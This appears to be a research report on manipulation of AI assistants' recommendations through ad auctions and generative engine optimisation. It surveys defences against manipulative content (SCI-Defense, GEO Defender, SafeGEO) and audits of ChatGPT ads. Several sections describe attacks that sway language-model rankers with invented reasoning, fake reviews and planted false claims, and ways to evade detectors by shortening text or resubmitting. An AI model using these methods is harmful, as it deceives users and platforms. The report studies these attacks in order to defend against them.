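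A bidder here controls only the value it reports. The platform calculates the bidder's prices from the other advertisers' reports, then picks the option that is best for the bidder according to the bidder's own report. Since a bidder's report can't change the options or prices it is offered, it seems to have no reason to lie. The researchers say this guarantees honest bidding, but they don't give a formal proof.

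The argument also assumes that the brands don't affect each other. An advertiser's reported value helps set its rivals' prices, so if a rival's influence reduces the advertiser's own mentions, the advertiser may gain by misreporting its value to make the rival's menu more expensive. The researchers tested 100 pairs of brands on three small models and found that each brand's mentions depended mainly on its own neurons, with some interaction between brands. Some interaction is hard to avoid because the system scales the whole layer back to its original strength after amplifying a brand's neurons, which slightly weakens everything else. Whether the interaction is enough to make lying profitable depends on the brands and prices.

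The evidence on users comes from a language model that scored answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence and how willing a user would be to click. Most of the tests measured advertising success by counting how often the brand's name appeared. When the platform gave users more weight in setting prices, the language model's scores improved and revenue fell, in one case to zero.

Rewriting a product page just before an auction wouldn't help a bidder here, because no ad text enters the auction. But the answer contains no separate ad that a platform could label or that a user could compare with a landing page. In the charity example, the user asked for a judgement about credibility, and the order of the organisations depended partly on who had paid. The judge could still give full marks to a fluent, relevant answer that put a worse charity first.

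## GEO Defender and SCI-Defense: detecting text written to sway the model

Most of the auctions described so far take an ad's relevance score as given. A platform can intervene earlier by detecting manipulative text before it affects the ranking or the answer. SCI-Defense, first published in May 2026, checks product listings and short web passages for such text. GEO Defender, published in September 2026, checks the web pages an assistant reads before it answers.

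### Why older filters miss persuasive text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each calculated from the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary prose scores low, while jumbled word fragments like those Kumar and Lakkaraju's search produced score very high. A perplexity filter removes any text that scores above a limit. This works against gibberish, but it can miss a sales pitch written by a language model, because another model can easily predict the text. Researchers have also built natural-sounding attacks on rankers.

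Other filters have similar gaps. An injection filter looks for instructions addressed to the model, and a safety classifier looks for violence, fraud and other prohibited content. A sales argument doesn't have to contain either. Fact checking doesn't help against the rewrites that Li and colleagues study, because they keep the original page's facts.

Yu and colleagues measured how well older filters catch the two readable attacks of Jin and colleagues, the invented reasoning and the invented customer reviews:

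| Filter | Reasoning caught | Reviews caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Published list of suspicious phrases | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |

The phrase list catches most of the reasoning because it includes words such as "first", "then" and "step", but honest sellers use those words too.

Common filters also fail when a page does contain a falsehood. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) used a language model to plant a false claim in one of the five web sources for each of 247 questions. Without a defence, the average attack success rate across three open models was 55.7%, counting answers that hedged the claim or gave it alongside the truth as half a success. IBM's Granite Guardian reduced this to 54.0%, a change that could be due to chance, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 52.5%.

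A third defence, from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, prompts the answering model to check whether its draft agrees with the pages it retrieved. A draft that repeats a false claim can pass because the claim is on one of those pages. With a Qwen model, the check refused 12 answers when no source had been altered and only 8 when one had. With Llama 4, attack success fell to 0.4%, but Zheng and colleagues also tested unaltered sources and found that the check refused 98.4% of those answers, so it blocked attacks by refusing almost everything.

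### SCI-Defense: scoring persuasion

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that successful attacks give the ranking model a reason to put a listing first. Many do this with old sales techniques. In one example, the text for a car engine hose describes trying several brands, criticises rivals by name and ends with a verdict. This text moved the hose from tenth place to first.

SCI-Defense has a language model, the judge, score each listing from 0 to 1 on five techniques:

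- piling up certifications and endorsements;
- appeals to popularity;
- false urgency;
- attacks on competitors;
- a story or chain of reasoning that leads to "choose this one".

The judge receives the listing's full text and the names of competing listings, but not the user's question. Its instructions contrast a factual and a manipulative use of each technique. For example, a single safety certification should score low, while many endorsements together should score high. The judge does not assess whether claims are true or relevant.

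The five scores sⱼ combine into

S = max(Σ wⱼsⱼ, b(m))

where the wⱼ are fixed weights, m is the highest of the five scores, and b(m) is a boost that applies when m is high. The hose text scored 0.9 for its guided story, 0.8 for attacking competitors and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum is only 0.34, but the boost raises the total to 0.65, which is enough for a flag. Without the boost, SCI-Defense would have caught only 4% to 5% of the attacks. The boost also makes flags easy to explain, because one technique is normally responsible.

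Two smaller checks run beside the judge. One measures perplexity in short stretches of text, so that a few words of gibberish are detectable even in a long, normal description. The other measures signs of inflated relevance, such as an unusual density of words from the query. After the ranking model orders the listings, SCI-Defense moves any flagged listing to the bottom. It records the judge's scores and which check flagged the listing, so the platform can give the seller a reason and consider an appeal.

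Since the May version of the paper, Yu and colleagues have narrowed the threat named in its subtitle from "Manipulation Attacks from Generative Engine Optimization" to "Persuasion-Structured Manipulation". They also removed a signal that measured how similar the listings were to one another. Without it, the system caught 90% of the reasoning and 96% of the reviews, up from 81% and 71%. They made this change after seeing test results, which they disclose, but they chose the new threshold on separate data. Correcting the number of honest texts from 5,654 to 5,754 raised the false-alarm rate slightly, to 1.2%.

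The main test covers 1,152 attacks on 480 Amazon searches and 96 web searches. SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. The share of attacked items that finished in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%, below the 16.5% that got there with no attack. So a caught seller ends up worse off than if it had been honest, which filtering alone doesn't achieve.

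A platform could instead paraphrase or shorten every listing before ranking. In a smaller test, paraphrasing blocked 98 of 105 successful attacks, while shortening and SCI-Defense each blocked 104. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three and shortening pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Paraphrasing and shortening also don't identify the manipulator.

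Results may well be somewhat weaker elsewhere. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, and a model may recognise text from its own family more easily. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the attacks, and TopCited.ai, which the paper lists as an affiliation, already uses the system commercially.

### What SCI-Defense misses

Detection drops sharply on web passages, to 50% of the reasoning and 77% of the reviews. An argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch, so the judge has fewer signs of manipulation to detect.

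Yu and colleagues then tried other kinds of text on Amazon products without adjusting the system. The last column shows how often the text improved the target's rank.

| Text | Flagged | Rank improved |
|---|---|---|
| Added: invented certifications and endorsements | 100% | 19.2% |
| Added: invented ratings and popularity | 100% | 20.8% |
| Added: inflated specifications | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Added: several mild appeals | 25.8% | 21.7% |
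| Added: block of search terms | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Added: long list of uses | 0.8% | 17.5% |
| Rewritten: invented quotations | 69.8% | 12.7% |
| Rewritten: invented citations | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Rewritten: added statistics | 2.7% | 14.0% |
| Rewritten: more confident tone | 2.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewritten: honest changes of style | 1.3–2.1% | 11.5–15.8% |

The low detection rates for the rewrites are less of a problem than they appear, because honest changes of style improved a product's rank about as often as added statistics or a confident tone. Those methods therefore gave manipulators little extra advantage. The failure to flag most added blocks of search terms is more serious, because those blocks raised the target's rank in more than a third of searches.

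The system is also poor at detecting optimised strings. The judge flagged none of the 1,776 such texts that another research group had released, because they contain no sales argument. The perplexity check caught about 22% of them.

### GEO Defender: learning from originals and rewrites

Li and colleagues train a reranker on original pages and versions rewritten by a GEO tool, without specifying in advance which techniques are suspicious. For each question, they train it to rank both the original and another relevant, unaltered page above the rewritten one. The second comparison is meant to keep the reranker from just learning quirks of the pairs.

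The starting point is a small open reranker whose scores convert into probabilities that add up to one across the candidate pages. Training adds a correction and leaves the original reranker unchanged. The defensive residual of page d measures the correction's effect:

r(d) = ln [new probability of d / old probability of d]

A negative residual means that the defence has demoted the page. In this invented example, all the pages are in one list:

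| Page | Old probability | New probability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten page | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.98 |
| Its original | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.41 |
| Another relevant page | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.41 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

For each preference, training minimises

−ln σ(β[r(preferred page) − r(rewritten page)])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two residuals widens. In the example the gap is 1.39 for both unaltered pages.

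The reranker could also reduce this loss by promoting one honest page far above another that had been nearly as relevant. A consistency term therefore adds a penalty:

[r(original) − r(other relevant page)]²

In the example the penalty is zero, because both probabilities rose by half. If the original page's probability had doubled to 0.60 while the other page's stayed at 0.20, the penalty would have been 0.69² = 0.48. The term penalizes the reranker for changing the relative probabilities of honest pages.

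Some rewritten pages still reach the answering model, so GEO Defender also gives that model an "experience library" of written rules. Each rule lists warning signs, signs that a page is reliable after all, and when the rule applies, followed by a recommendation to use the page normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it.

Li and colleagues wrote the library by having the answering model work through practice questions. Another model compared the successes with the failures and proposed rules to add, refine, merge or remove. The failures included both answers that used a rewritten page and answers that ignored good pages. The process used 36 practice cases, made from 12 questions and three GEO methods. It doesn't retrain the answering model, so a platform can use the library with a commercial model that it can't modify.

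### GEO Defender's results

The test has 616 cases, each with nine unaltered pages and one rewritten by a GEO method. Attack success is the share of answers that use the rewritten page as a source. The fixed warning in the table is a standard instruction to scrutinise sources that may be manipulated.

| Answering model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Fixed warning | GEO Defender | Benign evidence used with GEO Defender |
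|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 43.67% | 36.36% | 5.03% | 86.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 53.08% | 48.38% | 5.52% | 105.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 48.86% | 49.03% | 5.19% | 87.19% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 52.44% | 50.32% | 7.47% | 87.64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 52.11% | 50.81% | 7.79% | 103.84% |
| Average | 50.32% | 50.03% | 46.98% | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The last column shows how much the answers used unaltered pages, as a percentage of their use when no page had been rewritten. It can exceed 100% because a defended answer may draw on more of those pages. Without a defence, the average was 87.80%, because the answers relied partly on the rewritten page instead. GEO Defender reduced attack success without reducing the overall use of unaltered pages, whereas the fixed warning lowered the average to 83.31%. Answer quality, as scored by GPT-5.5, hardly changed.

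With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut attack success to 10.06%, the library alone cut it to 10.39%, and the two together cut it to 5.03%. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 2.3%, so some rewritten pages seem to be hard for both to stop. The library alone also lowered the use of unaltered pages to 77.99%, because the model became more cautious when more rewritten pages reached it.

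Three of the seven GEO methods, AgenticGEO, AutoGEO and MAGEO, supplied the practice cases. The defence worked about as well against two of the four methods not used for practice, the original GEO techniques and RAID-GSEO. The remaining two were GEO-SFE, which changes how a page is structured, and IF-GEO, which optimises a page for several queries at once. Protection against them varied more between answering models but was still substantial. A library written for one answering model also worked with the others, with attack success between 4.06% and 9.09% in every pairing.

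However, the 50.32% includes answers that would have cited the page without the rewrite. A defence that only removed the unfair advantage would return each page to its original citation rate. GEO Defender may push pages well below that, which deters manipulation but is harsh on honest publishers that used the same kind of tool. The 94.12% doesn't measure this effect, because it covers only pages that nobody rewrote.

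### Separating honest optimisation from false claims

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark to test this distinction. For each question, they rewrote the same page in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept the facts, and the other added the false claim. A good defence should block only the one with the false claim.

They also trained a small detector, C-GEO Guard, which blocks any passage whose embedding is too close to the average embedding of a known type of attack. It cut attack success from 55.7% to 29.2%. It blocked 2.2% of passages when the page had been rewritten honestly, about the same as the 2.3% for unaltered pages.

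When one source contained the false claim, C-GEO Guard blocked 10.3% of passages. The number of passages suggests that this figure covers all five sources, which would help explain how the guard halved attack success while blocking so few. If a fifth of the passages came from the altered page, the guard blocked roughly 42% of that page's passages.

The result depends on how closely new attacks resemble the training examples. When a different model wrote the false pages from the same instructions, attack success fell by 60.4%, but accuracy on honestly optimised pages also fell, from 86.8% to 82.6%. With independently written instructions, attack success fell by only 32.0%.

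False alarms can also help an attacker. On Llama 4, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that removing an honest passage can remove the evidence that contradicts the false claim.

### Comparing a seller's claims with other evidence

A platform can also have the model check a seller's claims instead of looking for manipulative writing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeGEO* on 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs. They chose products that were not the best match for the user and rewrote one seller-controlled source to promote each. For example, a seller's page might state that a transcription tool's cheapest plan includes single sign-on, while the pricing page shows that it doesn't.

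The researchers compared five changes to the recommending model's instructions. These are the shares of trials in which the promoted product reached the top three, averaged over eight realistic attacks:

| Instructions | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands found in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
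| Weigh all sources, not just the most prominent | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| List supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Truthful rewrite, no defence | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

Telling the model to ignore commands barely helps, since most of the attacks work through claims. Asking it for reasons can backfire, probably because the manipulated source contains reasons it can cite. Having it list the evidence before ranking works best, with a reduction of up to 39.2 percentage points, but the promoted product still reaches the top three far more often than after a truthful rewrite.

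The benefit seems to come from making the model detect the product's flaw. In an analysis of Gemma's answers, the promoted product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when the model missed the flaw, and still did so 58.6% of the time when the model detected it.

### How many flags would be correct?

Suppose a platform has 1,000 ads, 20 of them manipulated, and its detector catches 90% of manipulated ads and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag 18 of the 20 manipulated ads and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct.

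The table applies the same calculation to SCI-Defense's results on the reasoning attacks, at its normal threshold and at a looser one that Yu and colleagues also tested:

| Detector | Manipulated ads flagged | Honest ads flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates (90% and 5%) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| SCI-Defense, normal (89.6% and 1.2%) | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| SCI-Defense, looser (95.8% and 2.5%) | 19 | 25 | 44% |

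In the SCI-Defense test, about 94% of flags were correct, because one text in six was an attack. If only 2 of the 1,000 ads were manipulated, the detector with the assumed rates would still flag about 50 honest ads, and fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. Nobody has published how common manipulation is among ChatGPT ads, so we can't say which case is closer to reality.

A platform that automatically suspended all 67 flagged advertisers would mostly punish honest ones. It could instead pass flagged ads to a human reviewer or a second detector. If the second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would flag 16 of the 18 manipulated ads and only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. But two models that read the same text will often make the same mistakes. Click records or a comparison with the landing page would provide more independent evidence.

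### Bidders who adapt to the detector

Wen and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Choice* distinguishes tests that give every system the same edited sources from adaptive tests, in which an optimiser works against each system separately. The same distinction applies to defences. The main results above come from attacks prepared without access to the detector, so they show how well each defence catches sellers who don't try to evade it. Zheng and colleagues explicitly leave attacks designed around a detector to future work, and Yu and colleagues leave a full test of such attacks to future work.

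Yu and colleagues report one early form of adaptation, which was to shorten the attack texts. The original attacks had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts, so a simple length check caught most of them. Cutting the attacks to a normal length made that check useless, and SCI-Defense at its normal threshold also missed most of the attacks that succeeded. But the shortened texts reached the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, down from about 51% at full length.

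So a detector can be useful even when a seller knows how to evade it, if evading it makes the text less persuasive. A better measure of this would be the largest improvement in rank that a seller can get without being flagged, after as much testing as a real seller could realistically do. The shortened texts give only a lower limit on that improvement, because the researchers truncated existing attacks and did not search for the best short ones. The detection rate on old attacks doesn't measure it at all.

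Sellers can also make many attempts. If a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each manipulated ad, an advertiser that submits 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Judging the whole account makes that advertiser easier to catch, because the detector would flag about 18 of its 20 ads. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest advertiser with 20 ads would have five or more flagged only about 0.3% of the time. But real errors aren't independent. An honest company with a boastful house style might have nearly all its ads flagged, so a count of flags isn't enough to justify a suspension.

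An honest seller needs to know why SCI-Defense demoted its listing, but a manipulator can use the same explanation to revise its text and evade detection. A platform could give detailed reasons only when a verified business appeals, and limit how often an advertiser can resubmit. It would also have to protect the judge from manipulation, because the judge is a language model that reads the seller's text.

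### What carries over to paid ads?

SCI-Defense was tested on product listings and web passages, and GEO Defender on web pages. Neither test included paid ads, bids or context hints.

The most obvious difference is that ads are supposed to persuade. A shop may truthfully advertise a sale that ends on Sunday, or compare its prices with a competitor's. SCI-Defense's 1.2% false-alarm rate was measured on texts that rarely use such techniques strongly, so the rate for honest ads would probably be higher. A platform would need to set the threshold using real ads and allow claims of urgency or comparisons that it can verify.

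Persuasion is harder to justify in context hints, because no customer reads them. The judge could apply a stricter standard there, but it would probably miss hints like those in CHO-Bench. Those hints most resemble the long lists of uses, and SCI-Defense flagged only 0.8% of such lists. Limiting the number of hints therefore seems more promising than looking for sales language.

GEO Defender's reranker would be hard to train on new ads because they have no earlier, honest version for comparison. A platform could create training pairs by writing neutral descriptions from landing pages and then having a GEO tool rewrite them, but it is unknown whether the reranker would learn anything useful from 50-character ad titles. The experience library has no obvious role when ads appear below the answer, as in ChatGPT. If an advertiser has paid for a mention inside the answer, a rule telling the model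 to ignore the advertiser's text would conflict with the sale, so the platform would have to check the text before the auction.

SafeGEO's best defence relies on sources that contradict the seller. An ad platform often has only the ad and the advertiser's landing page, which may repeat the ad's false claims. The platform would have to look for independent evidence, at least for expensive or risky products.

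In an auction, a false alarm can also change the price. In this report's first example, advertiser B bid $3 with a relevance score of 0.8, beat A's combined score of 2.0 and paid $2.50 a click. Suppose a detector wrongly lowers B's score to 0.7. B still wins, with 2.1, but now pays 2.0/0.7 = $2.86 a click. Since 80% of users still click, the platform's revenue per showing rises from $2.00 to $2.29. The platform profits from the mistake, and B may never notice because it still gets the placement. Recording the score before and after each correction would let B contest the reduction and recover the extra 36 cents a click.

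## OpenAI's advertiser review and the outside audits of ChatGPT Ads

No one has published a test of the research detectors on ChatGPT's ads, so for now the main check on manipulative advertisers there is OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, describe three levels of review:

- When a business signs up, OpenAI assesses whether it is legitimate and eligible to advertise, and looks for signs of fraud. The business must give accurate information about its identity, ownership and affiliations.
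- When the business uploads an ad, OpenAI reviews the title, copy, media and landing page.
- Before an approved ad appears, OpenAI checks that the conversation is relevant and suitable. It excludes conversations about a user's grief or serious illness, for example.

OpenAI requires ads to be truthful, including about prices, results and comparisons with other products, and to match their landing pages. Advertisers may not use deceptive redirects or hide prohibited content from reviewers. For example, a seller may not show OpenAI a page about vitamins and send users to one selling a miracle cure. OpenAI does not allow ads to run if its systems can't evaluate them or their landing pages.

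Language models and other classifiers do most of the reviewing. OpenAI sends some cases to human reviewers, depending on severity, risk and the system's confidence. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers adds that an ad can't run until it has been reviewed, and that ads from unverified accounts may not run.

OpenAI keeps monitoring ads after approval, using user reports, automated metrics and quality evaluations. This matters because a seller can change its landing page once the ad is running. If an ad breaks the rules, OpenAI can reject it, show it less or require edits. It reserves closing the account for severe, repeated or deceptive violations.

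Closing accounts should deter manipulation, but OpenAI's policies include no figures on how often the review catches violations, how often it rejects honest ads or how many accounts OpenAI has closed. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out whether the penalties are large enough to make honest advertising more profitable than manipulation.

The ownership rule could also help against advertisers who use two accounts, since using two accounts made exaggeration so profitable in MOSAIC. OpenAI doesn't say in its policies whether accounts with the same owner count as one bidder in its auction.

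Most of the rules are about scams, false claims and unsuitable products. A truthful ad reworded only to raise its relevance score doesn't appear to break any of them.

### Does OpenAI review context hints?

OpenAI doesn't list context hints among the material it reviews, but it may still review them. It applies its content standards to "all ad assets" and names copy, images, video and landing pages only as examples. It also says it reviews "advertiser signals", but doesn't define the term. And it bans advertisers from defrauding the ad platform, which could cover an invented hint. So OpenAI could probably act against a false hint, but it doesn't say in its policies that it checks hints before they affect the ranking.

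OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, come closer to covering hints. They make advertisers responsible for the accuracy of their "Ad Materials", which include inputs, prompts, instructions and metadata, though this doesn't mean that anyone checks it. The terms also govern optional tools, such as one that writes ads, so they would cover a hint only if the advertiser supplied it for use with such a tool.

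The ad-writing tool makes review harder because it can adapt an ad to each user's conversation, and an advertiser can let OpenAI apply the new versions automatically. Reviewing the uploaded title and copy once can't cover these versions, so OpenAI would have to check each one as the tool produces it. The terms don't describe such a check. They leave the advertiser responsible for the claims, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Since the tool can draw on the advertiser's prompts and instructions, text that users never see could influence an ad's wording as well as its ranking.

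### What 91 fake accounts found

On 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first detailed outside study of the system. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, also discusses who sees the ads.

The study is a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers create fake accounts and record what a platform shows them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 accounts to represent users of different incomes, races and ethnicities, based on neighbourhood demographics. They ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, or about four runs of each prompt per account if spread evenly, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information companies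 placed about 57% of the ads, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of receiving one fell by about 2% (an odds ratio of 0.98). Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If 4% of a poorer account's conversations included an ad, about 1.5% of the richer account's would. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, because an odds ratio reported as 0.98 could be anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985. Across that range, the odds of an ad appearing in the richer account's conversations would be between 0.28 and 0.47 times the odds for the poorer account.

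The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. Race and income are the same for every conversation on an account, so the sample size for these comparisons is closer to 91 than to 127,000.

They don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people. The accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, advertisers may have chosen certain audiences, or the system may have valued those audiences differently.

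### How well do the ads match?

Studies of ChatGPT have found very different ad rates because they used different prompts, so a rate means little unless the prompts are known. Lurie and her colleagues collected fewer than 3 ads per 100 conversations. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts. SE Ranking, which specialises in search optimisation, used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, according to Kitson (2026) in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads on 72% of prompts that sounded like a shopper's, with phrases such as "best deals".

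SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven had no topical connection to the prompt. The share was more than half for prompts about news and politics and for prompts about relationships. Some of these ads may have matched ChatGPT's answer better than the prompt, like HelloFresh's ad in the muscle-building example.

Outside audits can also check whether OpenAI follows its placement rules. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. The ChatGPT ads may comply with the rules, because OpenAI excludes conversations about a user's own sensitive health condition but in April 2026 ended its blanket ban on ads in conversations that involve medical advice. A better test would compare pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user mentions being ill.

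### What the auditor can't see

An auditor who sees an off-topic ad can't tell why it won. The advertiser may have bid a lot, its hints may have overstated how well the product fits, or no better ad may have been available. In a relevance-weighted auction, a bid of $5 with a relevance score of 0.4 gives the same combined score as a bid of $2.50 with a relevance score of 0.8. The auditor can't see the bid or the relevance score, and because ChatGPT has one ad slot per answer, the auditor can't see the losing ads either.

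*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists limited observability, unrepresentative samples and biased inference among the difficulties of auditing a system from outside.

Auditors can learn more by buying ads themselves. The news site 404 Media placed two ads in ChatGPT saying that OpenAI was hiring people to read chats, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*. It reported that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and show ads to the matching users if there are more than 25,000 of them.

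A researcher who buys ads knows their own bid and hints. They could run the same ad with hints in randomly chosen weeks and without them in the others, then compare how often ChatGPT showed it. They would still see only totals, not the ad's relevance score or its rank against rivals. They should get OpenAI's permission first, because OpenAI forbids advertisers from reverse engineering its audience tools, including by trying to work out the underlying algorithms.

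A simpler test would be for OpenAI to give an auditor each ad's relevance score with and without its hints, which wouldn't require revealing anyone's bid.

### Do ads influence the answers?

OpenAI says that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. It calls this answer independence. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it likewise promises that ads "don't change ChatGPT answers".

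By default, ChatGPT can't see the ad below its answer. Choosing "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad shares it with the model, and later chats can refer back to that conversation if the user has turned on chat history. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT says about a shared ad. But the model does read the advertiser's text, so it is worth testing whether the kinds of text that swayed assistants in earlier experiments also work here.

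Answer independence, if it holds, depends on how OpenAI runs its system, because language models don't guarantee it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. When the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight, most recommended it, though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), an auditor must work out from a chatbot's answers alone whether the company that runs it has given it such a hidden goal.

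*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the same point about ordinary users, who can't check whether training has biased ChatGPT's answers towards a product.

SE Ranking's comparison of ads and answers seems to be the closest thing to an independent test so far. The answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%, according to Search Engine Land, which concludes that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer.

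The low percentages can't show that, because we don't know how often the same answers would have mentioned those brands without the ads. If the rate without ads were 2.22%, advertising would have doubled it.

Comparing answers that came with an ad to answers that didn't wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's ad system uses the conversation to choose an ad, so an answer about running shoes can lead to an ad for running shoes. Ads and answers would match more often than by chance even if the ads had no influence on the answers.

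Comparing answers before and after a date doesn't by itself show what caused a change. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed 206,412 ChatGPT responses and found that the average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 before OpenAI announced ads. It concluded that OpenAI had been preparing to make money from the answers. But an ordinary update to the model or its search tool could have had the same effect.

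### A paired audit

A better test would run the same prompts before and during a real campaign and compare the advertised brand with a similar one that isn't advertising. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used paired designs in two studies of ads on TikTok. The studies recorded 80,169 videos, 24,255 of them ads, and one used the price of the user's device as a stand-in for income.

For ChatGPT, the audit could work like this:

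1. Recruit an advertiser that hasn't yet used ChatGPT, and choose a comparison brand that ChatGPT mentions about as often.
2. Write several hundred prompts to which either brand would be a reasonable answer.
3. Run every prompt in new conversations before the campaign, on accounts that are eligible for ads and have memory switched off.
4. Start the campaign on a randomly chosen date, leave both brands' websites alone, and run the prompts again.
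5. Calculate how much the advertised brand's share of mentions changed, and subtract the change for the comparison brand.

Leaving the websites unchanged matters because ChatGPT may search the web before it answers. A new landing page could lead it to mention the brand more often even if the ad system did not influence its answers. The comparison brand helps separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of a model update.

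The researchers could also run the prompts in Temporary Chats, which don't show ads. If mentions rose only in ordinary chats, the cause would probably be how ChatGPT handles ads during a conversation. A rise in both would suggest a broader change, such as one made in training.

The number of pairs needed for one brand is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where a pair is the same prompt run once before the campaign and once during it, δ is the change in the mention rate that the audit should detect, and d is the share of pairs in which only one of the two answers mentions the brand. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

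Suppose the brand starts at 4.44%, the rate Search Engine Land reports. For the middle column of the table, I assume ChatGPT answers the same prompt fairly consistently, so that 1.5% of pairs mention the brand only before the campaign. For the last column, I assume the two answers in each pair are no more alike than answers to different prompts.

| Change to detect | Pairs needed, consistent answers | Pairs needed, unrelated answers |
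|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 11,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 7,400 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 |

Subtracting the comparison brand's change also adds that brand's random variation to the result. If the two brands vary equally and independently, detecting a one-point change takes about 6,300 pairs instead of 3,100.

Auditors also learn less from repeating a few prompts many times than from using more prompts. With 20 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.05 between the changes in those pairs, the audit needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many pairs. That comes to about 12,000 pairs, or 24,000 answers to some 600 prompts. This is feasible, since Lurie and her colleagues ran five times as many conversations, and Evertune ran almost 4,000 prompts a day for four weeks.

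Even if the audit found nothing, OpenAI might still be favouring advertisers by less than one point, or favouring only those that spend much more. Testing 20 campaigns would help, but it would produce one false alarm on average, so the researchers would need a stricter threshold for each campaign.

### Users often don't notice

If researchers struggle to measure the influence, users are unlikely to notice it. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inserted product ads into its answers. They picked each product at random from ten "bidders" for the topic. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, one with unlabelled ads or one with labelled ads.

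Even with a label, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. That percentage equals 29 out of 59, and 59 people would be about a third of all participants, so it probably covers only the group shown labelled ads. If so, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Participants often noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as an ad.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads had a label, they found the chatbot less trustworthy. A company that cares mainly about ratings would therefore have a reason to leave the label out. Very few people clicked the label, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, so Tang and colleagues suggest putting ad controls in the conversation.

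These results don't apply directly to ChatGPT, whose ads appear in a separate unit below the answer. They are more relevant to the auctions that put paid mentions inside an answer. Even a user who recognises a paid mention doesn't know what the assistant would have recommended without it.

### Four levels of influence

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

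influence = P(product recommended, with the intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

An intervention is anything done to the system in someone's commercial interest. The paired audit estimates the difference an intervention makes for one advertiser, using mentions as a proxy for recommendations. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels at which an intervention can work, each of which needs a different kind of audit.

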